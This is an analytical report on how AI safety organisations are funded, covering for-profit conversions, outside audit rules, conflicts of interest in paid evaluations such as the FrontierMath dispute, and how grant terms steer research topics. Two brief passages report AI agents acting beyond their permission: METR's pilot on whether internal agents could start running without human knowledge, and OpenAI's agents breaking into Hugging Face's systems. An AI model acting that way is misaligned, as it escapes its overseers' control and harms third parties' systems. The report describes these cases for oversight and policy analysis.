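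A charity can't give its assets to private owners, so Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to keep, then bought it from the nonprofit at that price. The nonprofit's remaining money must go towards its original mission. Apollo also reserved some board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. It still expects philanthropy to pay for its governance work and some of its research.

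Luthien (2026), a much smaller group developing products for the coding agent market, had more immediate reasons to convert. It had joined an accelerator (a short programme for new companies) that accepts only for-profits. Grant cycles were too slow for its market, and it was still waiting for the IRS to decide on its tax status. Its charter allows for a mission director like Apollo's, but Luthien has put off appointing one and set no deadline.

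Investment gives a group more runway, but the group must then grow fast enough to attract the next round or live on its sales. It also remains exposed to a fall in AI share prices, which would probably make investors as cautious as donors, and it has fewer charitable funders to turn to.

### Demand from audit rules

New rules should increase demand for outside testing. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

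The White House announced the December deadline only four weeks in advance, which favours auditors that the companies already know. With so little notice, an auditor may also have to agree a price before it knows what standards it will be checking. If the price is too low, a large firm can absorb the loss, but the example organisation could lose months of research time.

The market may also be small. If each of the six companies spent $5 million a year on audits, the total would be $30 million, less than 2% of the grants that funders in Manifund's table expect to make in 2026. Much of that $30 million could go to accountancy and security firms, which have long experience of auditing internal controls. Small safety groups know more about how models behave, so they are probably better placed to test models than to audit whole companies.

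Insurance could be an obstacle. FAR.AI spent $15,731 on insurance in 2024, about 0.2% of its costs. An auditor that missed a dangerous fault could face claims far larger than its fee, so customers may insist on much more cover than a research group normally carries. The sponsor of a Model A project may refuse to take on that liability.

Security has a high fixed cost. A group that handles unreleased models needs well-protected computers, background checks on staff and somebody to manage both. If these and the extra insurance cost $150,000 a year, spreading that over the example organisation's 264 contract days would raise its break-even price by half, from $1,136 to $1,705 a day. A firm with 20 researchers on contracts would have to add only $57 to its daily price.

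Staffing may be the hardest requirement. A three-month audit by six people would take about 330 person-days and occupy most of the example organisation's staff, so funder B's project would probably stop. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that meaningful outside testing requires evaluators who work inside the developer with the same access as employees. Even two people on such an assignment would be a quarter of an eight-person team.

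Subcontracting is more realistic for most small groups. A larger auditor could carry the insurance and deal with the customer, while the small group tested for one kind of dangerous behaviour. FAR.AI's EU consortium works roughly this way, with specialists responsible for biological threats and evaluation engineering.

Small groups have about a year to prepare before the Illinois requirement starts in 2028, but they have to pay for the preparation themselves. If the example organisation hired two auditors in January 2027 and found no other customers for their work, it would spend its entire $300,000 reserve before the requirement began.

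## Paid work for AI companies and the independence of the results

Suppose the example organisation's $300,000 contract is with an AI company that wants a model tested, and the model does badly. If an unflattering report raises the chance of losing the contract from 20% to 40%, the report has an expected cost of $60,000, or about five months of one researcher's time. The director can see this cost even if the company applies no pressure.

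An AI company can also affect findings in ways that don't depend on money.

| | Paid test | Unpaid test with the company's help | Unpaid test of a public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company helps choose the question | Usually | Often | No |
| Company controls access to the model | Yes | Yes | Only as it does for any user |
| Company can review or delay publication | If the contract allows it | If the access agreement allows it | No |
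| Company can refuse further work | Yes | Yes, by refusing access next time | No |

A company's influence over which questions are studied is probably the hardest kind to detect, because the research itself need not contain any errors. The company can pay for honest tests of only those dangers on which its model does well. UK AISI lists the freedom to choose which risks to examine as an advantage of independent testing.

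METR takes no money from AI companies, but the companies it studied had some control over its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In this pilot, METR investigated whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and confidential information about how they monitored them. The companies could not veto the public report, although METR had needed approval for some earlier ones. However, each company could remove its own confidential information from the report. Until a company approved the use of that information, it could also leave the pilot without any announcement.

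METR was unusually frank about how this affected its judgement. Because it depends on good relationships with the companies, it offered them the option to withdraw silently, was fairly slow to object to redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, though a careful evaluator might have dropped some of them anyway. METR stands by its findings.

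Silent exits are a bigger problem for readers. Suppose ten companies join a pilot like this and two have dangerous models. If those two leave quietly, the public reads only about the eight safe ones. Every published finding is correct, but readers underestimate the risk. All four companies that METR named stayed to the end, but an outsider couldn't tell whether a fifth had left.

Better technology can remove some, but not all, of a company's control over an evaluation. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. It tested Google's Gemini model on encrypted questions that Google never saw, while Google kept the model's weights hidden from AVERI. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The encryption stopped Google from preparing for the questions, but AVERI gave its results to Google in a confidential report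 and published no safety score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a payer's role concerns FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI announced in November 2024, with problems by more than 60 mathematicians. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark, owned them, and had access to most of the solutions, but many people believed that Epoch would keep the questions and answers private.

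| Date | What Epoch disclosed |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Nothing public about OpenAI. Epoch had told some contributors that an AI company was paying, but not which one. |
| 20 December 2024 | A new version of the paper thanked OpenAI for its support, on the day OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. |
| January 2025 | After public criticism, Epoch explained that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions. |

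The criticism began with a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. It pointed out that contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not even to email each other about the problems, to prevent leaks. Some of them would probably have refused the work if they had known that an AI company would get the answers.

Epoch AI's contract was partly to blame for the delay in naming OpenAI as FrontierMath's funder. Epoch explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before the November launch and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract did allow Epoch to tell every contributor that an AI company was paying, and Epoch had not done so consistently. Tamay Besiroglu, replying for Epoch on LessWrong, called this a mistake and said Epoch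 should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable condition.

Critics also worried about what OpenAI could do with the problems. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on them. One commenter told Epoch to get the promise in writing, and a contributor answered that even a written promise would be hard to check. Even without training on the problems, OpenAI could test many small experimental models on them and keep whichever design changes raised the score, while its competitors had no access to them. Epoch's defenders thought this advantage was small compared with the value of telling the public how good AI had become at mathematics.

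The dispute also cast doubt on o3's score of about 25%. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. Epoch was preparing 50 problems for this test and would not give OpenAI the solutions. Besiroglu's first reply had described this set as if it already existed.

A set of 50 problems is a fairly weak check. If a model's true success rate is 25%, chance alone will usually put its score on 50 problems between 13% and 37%. The set could expose a model that had memorised most of the other answers, but not one with a small unfair advantage. Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and reported a score of about 10%. This was a different version of the model, tested with different settings and problems, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

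There is no evidence that OpenAI's money led Epoch to write easier problems or report a false score. The funding damaged trust, mainly because it was kept secret. Several commenters said they would not have minded the funding if they had known about it.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish that information. OpenAI hired Epoch for two more FrontierMath jobs in 2026, including an audit of the benchmark's data, and Google DeepMind had Epoch evaluate a mathematics system on it (Epoch AI). Our World in Data, which republishes FrontierMath scores, tells readers that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and that its models are among those tested. Epoch doesn't seem to have lost its largest donor over the affair, since Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7 million in general support in October 2026.

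### What organisations promise now

Organisations that test AI models or study their developers have very different rules about money. The table also includes Astralis Foundation, which funds such organisations.

| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Ties that remain |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None, and no gifts from staff of frontier AI companies | Free use of models |
| AVERI | No cash from frontier developers | Gifts from non-executive staff; offers of free model use |
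| FAR.AI | At most 10% of revenue | Confidentiality agreements |
| Epoch AI | Paid projects, which it discloses | Some of its funds are in AI and chip shares |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees | May sell products to companies it tests |
| Astralis Foundation | None from major AI companies or their staff | Depends on its other donors |

METR writes that it "has not accepted funding from AI companies", but it uses their models for free, through "significant free tokens". It was once less strict about gifts. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that it was open to donations from AI company employees if they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. She also listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives. That conflict remains, because a company could stop supplying tokens as easily as it could end a contract.

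AVERI still accepts donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which METR now refuses. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists "several non-executive employees and alums of frontier AI companies" among AVERI's donors and says that no donor provides most of its money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it free credits to use their models. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) reports that AVERI accepts such credits but takes no cash from the developers. Excluding executives makes sense because they have the most to lose from an unfavourable audit, but an ordinary employee may also own shares worth millions.

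Apollo Research, by contrast, asks AI companies to pay "fair market value" and rules out payment that depends on the result (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It also refuses other grants and investments from companies whose models it tests, and keeps staff from working on evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest.

Apollo published these norms eight weeks before it announced that it was becoming a for-profit company. It plans to offer its monitoring tools first to the companies that build or use the most advanced AI agents. If one company bought both a tool and an evaluation, Apollo could lose two sources of income over a critical report. The norms don't address this. American law has restricted the same combination in accounting since 2002, by barring auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies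 they audit.

The 10% limit in FAR.AI's policy can't solve the problem of confidentiality. FAR.AI's confidentiality agreements often prevent it from discussing tests of unreleased models, although it refuses any agreement that would limit its comments on public ones (*We are committed to transparency*). FAR.AI may therefore be unable to warn the public about a dangerous model until after its release, when the company has less reason to change its plans.

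### Evidence from other fields

These policies are based on the belief that payment affects findings. Researchers have measured this for pollution audits and medical studies, but not for AI evaluations.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues ran a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which they reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there had to hire and pay an auditor to measure their pollution. The researchers moved 233 of 473 factories to a new system, in which:

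- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee
- other engineers repeated some of the measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and the factories they audited also cut pollution.

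This is strong evidence that an auditor who depends on the customer can produce very bad data. But the trial changed four things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing the factories' control over payment. METR has made only that one of the four changes. The companies still decide whether to take part in its assessments, and nobody routinely repeats its measurements.

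The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI. An engineer can compare a pollution reading with a legal limit, but an AI evaluator often has to judge what a model's behaviour means, which leaves more room for unconscious leniency. On the other hand, AI evaluators publish many of their methods in a small field where people know one another, so inventing results would be risky.

The medical evidence is closer to research than to auditing. Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues reviewed 75 papers on drug and medical device studies in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). Industry-sponsored studies had favourable results 27% more often than other studies, and favourable conclusions 34% more often. For example, if half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the industry-sponsored studies would.

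The industry studies scored no worse on the usual quality checks, and more of them reported adequate blinding (keeping patients or researchers unaware of who gets which treatment). So the difference may come from what the sponsors tested, what they compared it with, or which results they published. Some of the difference may be innocent, because a company has more reason to pay for a study of a drug that looks likely to work. For AI, this suggests that a reader could check a paid evaluation carefully, find no fault in it, and still be misled by the choice of test.

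Unlike drug companies, AI companies often need to find a model's faults before release, because a dangerous model could harm their customers and reputation. A company may therefore want an honest report for itself and a flattering one for the public. In that case, bias is more likely to enter when the results are published than during the tests.

### Donors with a stake in AI companies

An organisation that refuses money from AI companies may still be funded by people who profit from them. METR can't accept $100 from an engineer at Anthropic, but it accepts grants on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. The rule is easy to apply and excludes the people closest to METR's work, but it doesn't depend on how much money a donor has at stake.

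SaferAI, the Paris group that reviewed UK AISI's methods, also publishes ratings of how well AI companies manage risk. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a Substack article, reports that Tallinn is SaferAI's main funder and that an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. Anthropic consistently ranks first in the ratings, but this is poor evidence of favouritism because Anthropic may have the best practices. SaferAI has also cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which is some evidence against favouritism.

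Astralis avoids more of these conflicts than METR does. It takes no money from major AI companies, their employees, governments, or political parties active in AI policy, according to Manifund. No single donor dominates its pooled fund. This rule will require it to turn down more funding if AI company employees become the field's main source of new money.

A different conflict of interest arises when a funder invests in companies. Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026 that by default neither it nor Good Ventures would keep shares in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they back. They will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient has no financial interest in companies that its AI policy grants might affect. The foundation reports that Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

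This removes most of the incentive, but Coefficient also gives the malaria charity grants, so it would still have some reason to welcome a rise in the shares. The policy applies to investments that Coefficient and Good Ventures make, not to Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic. It also doesn't address new donors. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Semafor describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to handle much of the new giving. Coefficient could end up funding scrutiny of Anthropic with money from people who own part of the company.

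An intermediary can put some distance between a company and the researchers it funds. OpenAI contributes to UK AISI's alignment grants, and UK AISI chooses the projects. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* cites UK AISI's existing grant process and its pool of expert-reviewed proposals. OpenAI could still stop contributing because of an unwelcome paper, but it would then be withdrawing money from the whole programme.

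Philanthropy also pays for some of the scrutiny that AI companies request. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. Redwood runs largely on money from Coefficient (TNW), which made it less dependent on OpenAI for income, but OpenAI still chose the investigators.

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies has one less incentive to play down dangers, but relying on donors may give it an incentive to exaggerate them. Many people who give to AI safety believe that advanced AI is very dangerous, so an alarming result may help an organisation raise money from them.

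### The case for taking the companies' money

Supporters of paid work can argue that it is fairer to donors, who otherwise pay for tests that the companies need and can easily afford. Apollo also wants evaluation to become an established industry, which it thinks requires fair pay.

Paid work can also make the tests more realistic. Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who works inside the company for months can study those earlier stages, but few small organisations could lend staff for that long without payment.

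METR's pilot showed that a group can get this access without a paid contract. But a company in a free pilot is doing a favour, whereas a contract would give it obligations. A good contract could fix the publication date, limit redactions to real secrets and require the company to pay even if it withdrew. Contracts don't always include such terms, and Epoch's contract for FrontierMath made it harder for Epoch to be open. A small group that badly needs the income is also in a weak position to ask for better terms.

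Evaluators with commercial clients can still speak out in public. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified to the US Senate in September 2026 that tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. This is only modest evidence of independence, because a general warning about AI also helps to sell Apollo's services. Harsh criticism of a named client would be stronger evidence.

Paid work also makes a group less dependent on philanthropists. Good Ventures stopped funding whole areas of work in 2024, and a group with paying customers would have had other income. If a finding annoyed the example organisation's funder A and raised the chance of losing its $600,000 grant by the same 20 percentage points, the expected loss would be $120,000, twice that for the contract.

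## How funding arrangements affect which research is done

A customer can influence a paid test by choosing the question. Donors can have a wider effect without even discussing the research, because a team that needs a grant will usually consider its chances of getting one when choosing its next project.

Suppose funder B's grant to the example organisation is about to end, and the organisation's researchers have two ideas for their next project. One extends the project B already likes. The other is to develop a new theory of why AI models learn to deceive, which interests them more but may fail. Funding could push them towards the less risky idea in four ways.

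| Route | How it would work here | What would show that it operates |
|---|---|---|
| Topics named in requests for proposals | The open calls list the safer topic and leave out the theory | Researchers move to a topic after a call names it, while similar topics outside the call don't grow |
| Judgement of a few grantmakers | The people who decide think such theories lead nowhere | Different grantmakers give the same application different answers |
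| Grant length | The theory needs three years and the grant lasts one | Similar teams take on slower, riskier work when their grants are longer |
| Researchers' guesses | The director assumes that no funder wants theory and never asks | Researchers would choose other projects if their money were certain |

Guesses are the hardest of these to study because funders keep rejected proposals on file, but nobody records the proposals that a director decided not to write.

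### What lists of grants show

Coefficient Giving's public database sorts grants into funds that are too broad to show what researchers work on. According to Manifund, the database's main AI list had 189 grants worth $324.3 million for 2025, and 75 worth $240.6 million for 2026 by 1 November. The average grant rose from $1.7 million to $3.2 million. Some of the rise may come from missing entries and from Coefficient moving its small career-change grants to BlueDot in September. If the rest of the rise is real, it affects which topics get funded, because a subject that only a few individuals study is unlikely to attract a $3 million grant.

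Mox's recruiting notice, *Technical AI Safety Grantmaking Q+A with Open Philanthropy's Max Nadeau*, reports that technical safety grants were $40 million in 2024 and on course to exceed $130 million in 2025. Coefficient's total for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding was $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. If both sources define technical research the same way, its share of that total rose from about 24% to about 37%.

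Of the roughly $34 million SFF recommended in 2025, between $28.2 million and $30.6 million went to AI work, depending on how one classifies organisations with several causes. Biosecurity received about $2.6 million. The AI figure does not separate groups that study the inside of neural networks from groups that draft legislation.

Manifund's Trace database has the widest coverage, with more than 4,500 grants worth $2.8 billion since 2003. Users can break these down by cause area, but for some funders the database has little more than an estimated total. It itemises only 9% of the $47 million it attributes to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, so users cannot sort the other 91% by topic.

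Fellowships, which pair new researchers with experienced mentors, offer another way to count research by theme. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), Pranjal Garg collected projects and mentors' research streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labelled each with its themes. Garg treats each project as a senior researcher's bet on what will matter. The themes probably also help predict grant applications, since people tend to propose work they have learned to do.

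A count of projects does not account for their size, however. SPAR, a part-time, remote programme, offered more than 130 three-month projects in spring 2026. A small SPAR project counts as much as a MATS stream with several full-time researchers.

Fellowship organisers can also deliberately change the mix of topics. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" (interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models). A shift like this would change who applies for grants a year or two later, even if grantmakers' opinions stayed the same.

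Counting grants by topic can't prove that funders distort research. Suppose funders receive 60 proposals on interpretability and 10 on theory, and accept half of each. They will publish a list of 30 interpretability grants and 5 theory grants, although they had no preference between the two. Interpretability may also receive more money because it is more promising, in which case the money is well allocated.

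Telling these explanations apart would require the rejected proposals, which most funders keep private. Manifund is a partial exception because its proposals are public before anyone funds them. A researcher could sort them by topic and compare success rates, though the result would apply only to people willing to ask for money in public.

### Calls for proposals and the cost of changing topic

American medical research provides better evidence on whether money can move scientists to a new subject. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly lets applicants choose their own topics, but sometimes sets money aside for a particular subject and calls for applications. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers measured how closely the text of these calls matched each scientist's earlier work, then estimated how scientists' responses depended on the match and on the money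 available.

Myers found that it took a substantial amount of money to get scientists to move even slightly away from their existing work. This suggests that a funding call mostly attracts people who already study something similar. Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, and their productivity may more than offset the extra cost of persuading scientists to change direction.

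Switching to a new subject probably costs less in AI safety than in biology. A biologist may need new equipment, animals and staff, while an AI researcher can often use the same models and code. Most of the cost is researchers' salaries while they learn the new subject. If three of the example organisation's researchers, each paid $150,000 a year, needed three months to learn it, the switch would cost $112,500, more than a third of funder B's grant.

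NIH's scientists could also fall back on its open competition. A small AI safety group has fewer such options because most large funders choose whom to approach. An open call may therefore influence the group's choice of topic more than Myers' results suggest.

A very small programme at Lightcone gives some sign that funding can draw researchers to a topic. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports only work on how to build AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. Manifund reports that the fund's first round attracted more than 100 applicants and awarded $132,000 to eight of them, an average of $16,500. That is a lot of applicants for small grants on a narrow topic. But some will have studied corrigibility for years, and others may have described an existing project in the fund's vocabulary. Finding out how many changed direction would require comparing their proposals with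 their earlier papers.

The fund has also paid $75,000 in prizes for completed work. These prizes may encourage recipients to write more papers on the same subjects.

Apart Research, which nearly ran out of money in 2025, said that following open calls would have changed its agenda. This is useful first-hand evidence of the pressure, but it also shows that the pressure has limits, since Apart centred its public appeal on its existing programmes. Groups that do change their agenda to win a grant have little reason to announce it, so they may be much more common than public statements suggest.

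Funders' influence over research topics can be useful, because a funder that reads hundreds of proposals may notice a gap that no single research group can see. Coefficient's Project Tailwind, for example, publishes a list of initiatives it wants to fund and looks for people to start them. But researchers who disagree with the list have few other funders to apply to.

### Grant length and risky projects

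The example organisation's choice between its two ideas can depend entirely on how often it has to renew its grant. Suppose the safe project produces a useful paper each year, worth one point. The theory produces nothing for three years, then has a 25% chance of a result worth 20 points. Over three years, the theory is worth five points on average, and the safe project is worth three.

With a three-year grant, the team should choose the theory. Now suppose the grants are yearly, and the funder renews 90% of teams that have produced a paper but only 40% of those that haven't. The safe project is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 2.71 points. The theory has a 16% chance of getting through both renewals, so its value falls from 5 points to 0.8.

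The funder could fix this without making longer grants. If it renewed at least 74% of teams that had no results after a year, the theory would again be the better choice. The team would need to know this in advance, because otherwise its director would have to guess how the funder would treat failure.

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American research charity, with those funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). During the study period, HHMI appointed scientists for five years at a time, let them change direction, reviewed them leniently at first, and gave those it dropped time to wind down. NIH grants had shorter review cycles and funded a defined project, and scientists found them hard to renew after a failure.

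The study compared roughly 70 HHMI investigators with roughly 400 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied on NIH grants. The economists gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI group, then compared how the two groups' output changed over time. They estimated that HHMI's programme led scientists to publish 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. The HHMI scientists also moved into new subjects more often.

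The scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their work from before the appointment. The economists took this as a sign that the scientists were taking bigger risks, since people who had simply been better all along should have had fewer failures. But total output rose by about the same proportion, so failures probably made up no larger a share of their papers than of the comparison group's.

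The HHMI study is fairly strong evidence that funding terms can affect which research people do, but it isn't a clean test of grant length. HHMI also offered more money, freedom and prestige, and the study can't separate the effects of each. HHMI may also have picked scientists who were already about to do something remarkable, and adjusting for their past record wouldn't fully remove that bias.

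The results may not carry over to an eight-person group either. HHMI's investigators were already among the best in their fields and had the support of universities. A longer grant to an inexperienced team could just mean that it takes longer for anyone to notice the project isn't working. Researchers who expect very powerful AI within a few years also have less use for a result in year five.

### Do jobs and grants discourage ambition?

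AI safety researchers argued in May 2026 about how funding affects which research is done. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026), who works on interpretability, thanked people whose ambitious research hadn't worked out and complained that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition". Braun called research ambitious if it addressed fundamental problems and could greatly improve people's ability to control AI. Examples included deep learning theory, agent foundations (the mathematics of goals and rational choice), some interpretability work, and Steven Byrnes's research on brain-like AI.

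Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed about jobs, because many are at AI companies, where people end up working on whatever is important at the moment. He disagreed about funding. He was glad the Alignment Research Center had tried its theoretical approach, but couldn't think of an ambitious direction he wanted the field to encourage more. He thought interpretability had probably been bad for AI safety overall, mainly because its researchers could have done something more useful. He pointed out that Byrnes does have funding.

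Braun accepted that all the directions on the list had some funding. The complaint was partly about pay, since Byrnes could perhaps earn ten times as much doing less ambitious safety work at an AI company. Ordinary grants won't remove that difference. Braun also thought proposals without short-term milestones were very hard to judge, in AI safety and probably in any other field.

Max Nadeau, a grantmaker on Coefficient's technical safety team, replied with a figure. He could quickly think of around $40 million in grants over the previous year that met three conditions:

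- they paid for technical research
- the researchers were trying to reduce the risk of misaligned AI and knew the LessWrong literature well
- they were using mathematical methods to seek stronger assurances of safety.

Nadeau cited the $40 million of grants as evidence that funders could be discouraging ambition only to a limited extent, and said he wanted to spend more. The grants do show that ambitious work gets some funding. They would make up 31% of Coefficient's technical grants for the year if those totalled $130 million, the amount it expected for 2025. The true share was probably lower, because Coefficient's spending was growing quickly and many of the grants were recent.

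How hard the grants were to get depends on how much researchers requested, as well as on the $40 million awarded. Coefficient would have funded most of the ambitious mathematical work proposed if requests had totalled $50 million, but would have turned down 90% if they had totalled $400 million. Neither request total would include people who never applied because they expected to be refused.

Coefficient has since made larger bets. Resolution, which received the $160 million grant, absorbed Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Coefficient also named a $10 million grant for an institute being set up by Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician (Manifund lists the grant among the awards missing from the public database). However, a scientist with a famous prize is an easier bet than an unknown one, and Braun was mainly thanking people who had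 received no outside recognition.

Other replies questioned whether more ambition would help. Richard Ngo argued that it often makes research worse, because people ignore interesting questions they don't yet know how to scale up. Jacob Pfau thought the typical AI safety researcher was probably new to the field and shouldn't be much more ambitious. Adam Shai thought money was available for ambitious work but the bar was higher, which seemed reasonable to him because such work is harder to do well.

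One commenter thought the shortage was of people who could judge the proposals. The commenter guessed that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate many of them, and that these people usually had strong opinions and projects of their own. Braun believed that top interpretability researchers could review far more proposals than funders sent them. If so, funders could improve at least some decisions by asking more people to review proposals, although the reviewers would favour their own approaches.

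Some of the movement away from ambitious projects has nothing to do with grants. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and seven co-authors, describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on ambitious reverse-engineering of models over the previous year. The team now tries to solve problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well, and measures its progress by experiment. Google funds the team, so it doesn't need to please a foundation. It may have changed direction because the earlier approach produced disappointing results, though company jobs also create incentives, as Shlegeris and Braun agreed.

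Much of the dispute is about which research is valuable. Braun thinks ambitious work has much higher expected value, so Braun and Shlegeris could disagree about whether the same list of grants was biased. If a study found that longer grants led to more agent foundations research, Braun would be pleased, but Shlegeris might be worried.

### Research and advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy until it closed in 2025, complained that funders preferred almost any kind of research to political work. He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. He argued that the field already had about a dozen good policy ideas but nobody to turn them into bills and persuade Congress to pass them.

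Green-Lowe blamed the grantmakers. By his count, their teams had four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate. He thought they found research proposals easier to appreciate, and that friendships with researchers might unconsciously affect their decisions.

The two ratios are weaker evidence than they look, because the grantmakers' backgrounds could easily be a result of the field's make-up instead of its cause. If funders hired at random from a field with three researchers for every advocate, 75% of their staff would be researchers. The grantmakers' four-to-one ratio is 80%, a difference of two people on a team of 40.

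Training may steer people towards research before any grantmaker sees an application. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* reports a broad consensus that research is not the most neglected career in AI safety, although almost all entry programmes are for researchers. American law also makes research simpler than lobbying for private foundations to fund, whatever their staff's preferences, because foundations owe a penalty tax if they earmark grants for lobbying.

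A defender of the grantmakers could add that bad advocacy does more harm than bad research, because people mostly ignore a weak paper, while a clumsy lobbyist can alienate a senator whose vote the field needs later. Open Philanthropy's doubts about the centre's political skill fit this view. Green-Lowe would answer that a field with so few advocates can hardly develop good ones.

Advocacy has also received more support from some funders than from others. SFF supported both the Center for AI Policy and PauseAI US. Jaan Tallinn's published priorities for SFF include liability laws, speed limits for AI and certification of data centres, all of which would probably require persuading a government. This is decent evidence that grantmakers' and donors' opinions affect the balance, though it doesn't show which balance is right.

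Green-Lowe wanted funders to write down their criteria and score applications against them. He had spent five years helping American counties award grants for homelessness services this way. For example, a rehousing programme could earn up to three points for getting its clients health insurance and up to eight for providing as many homes as it had promised. Funders could still overrule the score if they explained why. He checked public biographies of staff at five AI safety funders and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation, where he said such methods were normal.

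He sent the funders a draft, and several people corrected details. He said the corrections did not change his main point, which was that the funders judged most AI governance applications informally and without set criteria.

Published criteria would reduce some of the guessing. Green-Lowe never knew how many meetings with officials or edits to bills his donors expected for their money. He said that if he had known in 2023, he might have turned down the job or changed what the centre did. Directors rarely describe how missing information affected their organisation's plans.

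Scoring would probably make Braun's problem worse. Counting meetings or amended bills suits a lobbying group, but a three-year theory project might score zero until its final month. A funder that used one scorecard for everything would push grantees towards work with early, countable results. It could avoid this by scoring only advocacy and leaving speculative research to expert reviewers, but applicants with unusual projects would still depend on the opinions of a few people.

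### Have more funders widened the range of work?

More funders should lead to more kinds of research if their interests differ. Judging by the aims that Manifund lists for them, they do differ, at least on paper.

| Funder | Stated interests within AI |
|---|---|
| Macroscopic | Preventing misuse, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between advanced AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | Safety work in Asia, including China, and in Europe; international cooperation |
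| OpenAI Foundation | Biological and cyber defence, model safety, effects on young people |
| SFF (Tallinn's priorities) | Legal and technical restrictions on AI; positive uses such as healthcare |
| Corrigibility Research Fund | AI systems that accept correction |

Good Ventures stopped funding AI welfare research in 2024. This table lists another funder for that work, but Macroscopic doesn't answer most proposals, so researchers may have no practical way to apply.

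The funders also share donors and judges. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both fund the grants made by SFF and Lightcone Commons. They account for about $15 million of the roughly $24 million in the tentative list of funders for the first Lightcone Commons round. Lowe Lundin, who heads the Transformative AI Fund, and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, are both among the 15 evaluators at Lightcone Commons. An applicant to all three programmes may encounter some of the same opinions more than once.

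Relying on the same donors matters less if different people decide how to spend the money. In SFF's 2026 round, the Freedom Track's evaluators directed $31.2 million, the Main Track's $13.5 million and the Fairness Track's $8 million, all from the same two donors. SFF changes its evaluators each round, so researchers could compare the recommendations that repeat applicants receive from different evaluators. The organisations would also have changed between rounds, so a better test would send the same application to randomly chosen evaluators.

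Regranting has probably widened the range of work funded at the smallest scale. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* reports that 22 regrantors have made 331 grants to 201 projects, totalling $5.1 million. Recent grants include $200,000 for the research group Forethought, $100,000 in bridge funding for Lyptus Research, and $60,000 for a fellowship for people who blog about AI. A large foundation would be unlikely to spend weeks investigating the fellowship.

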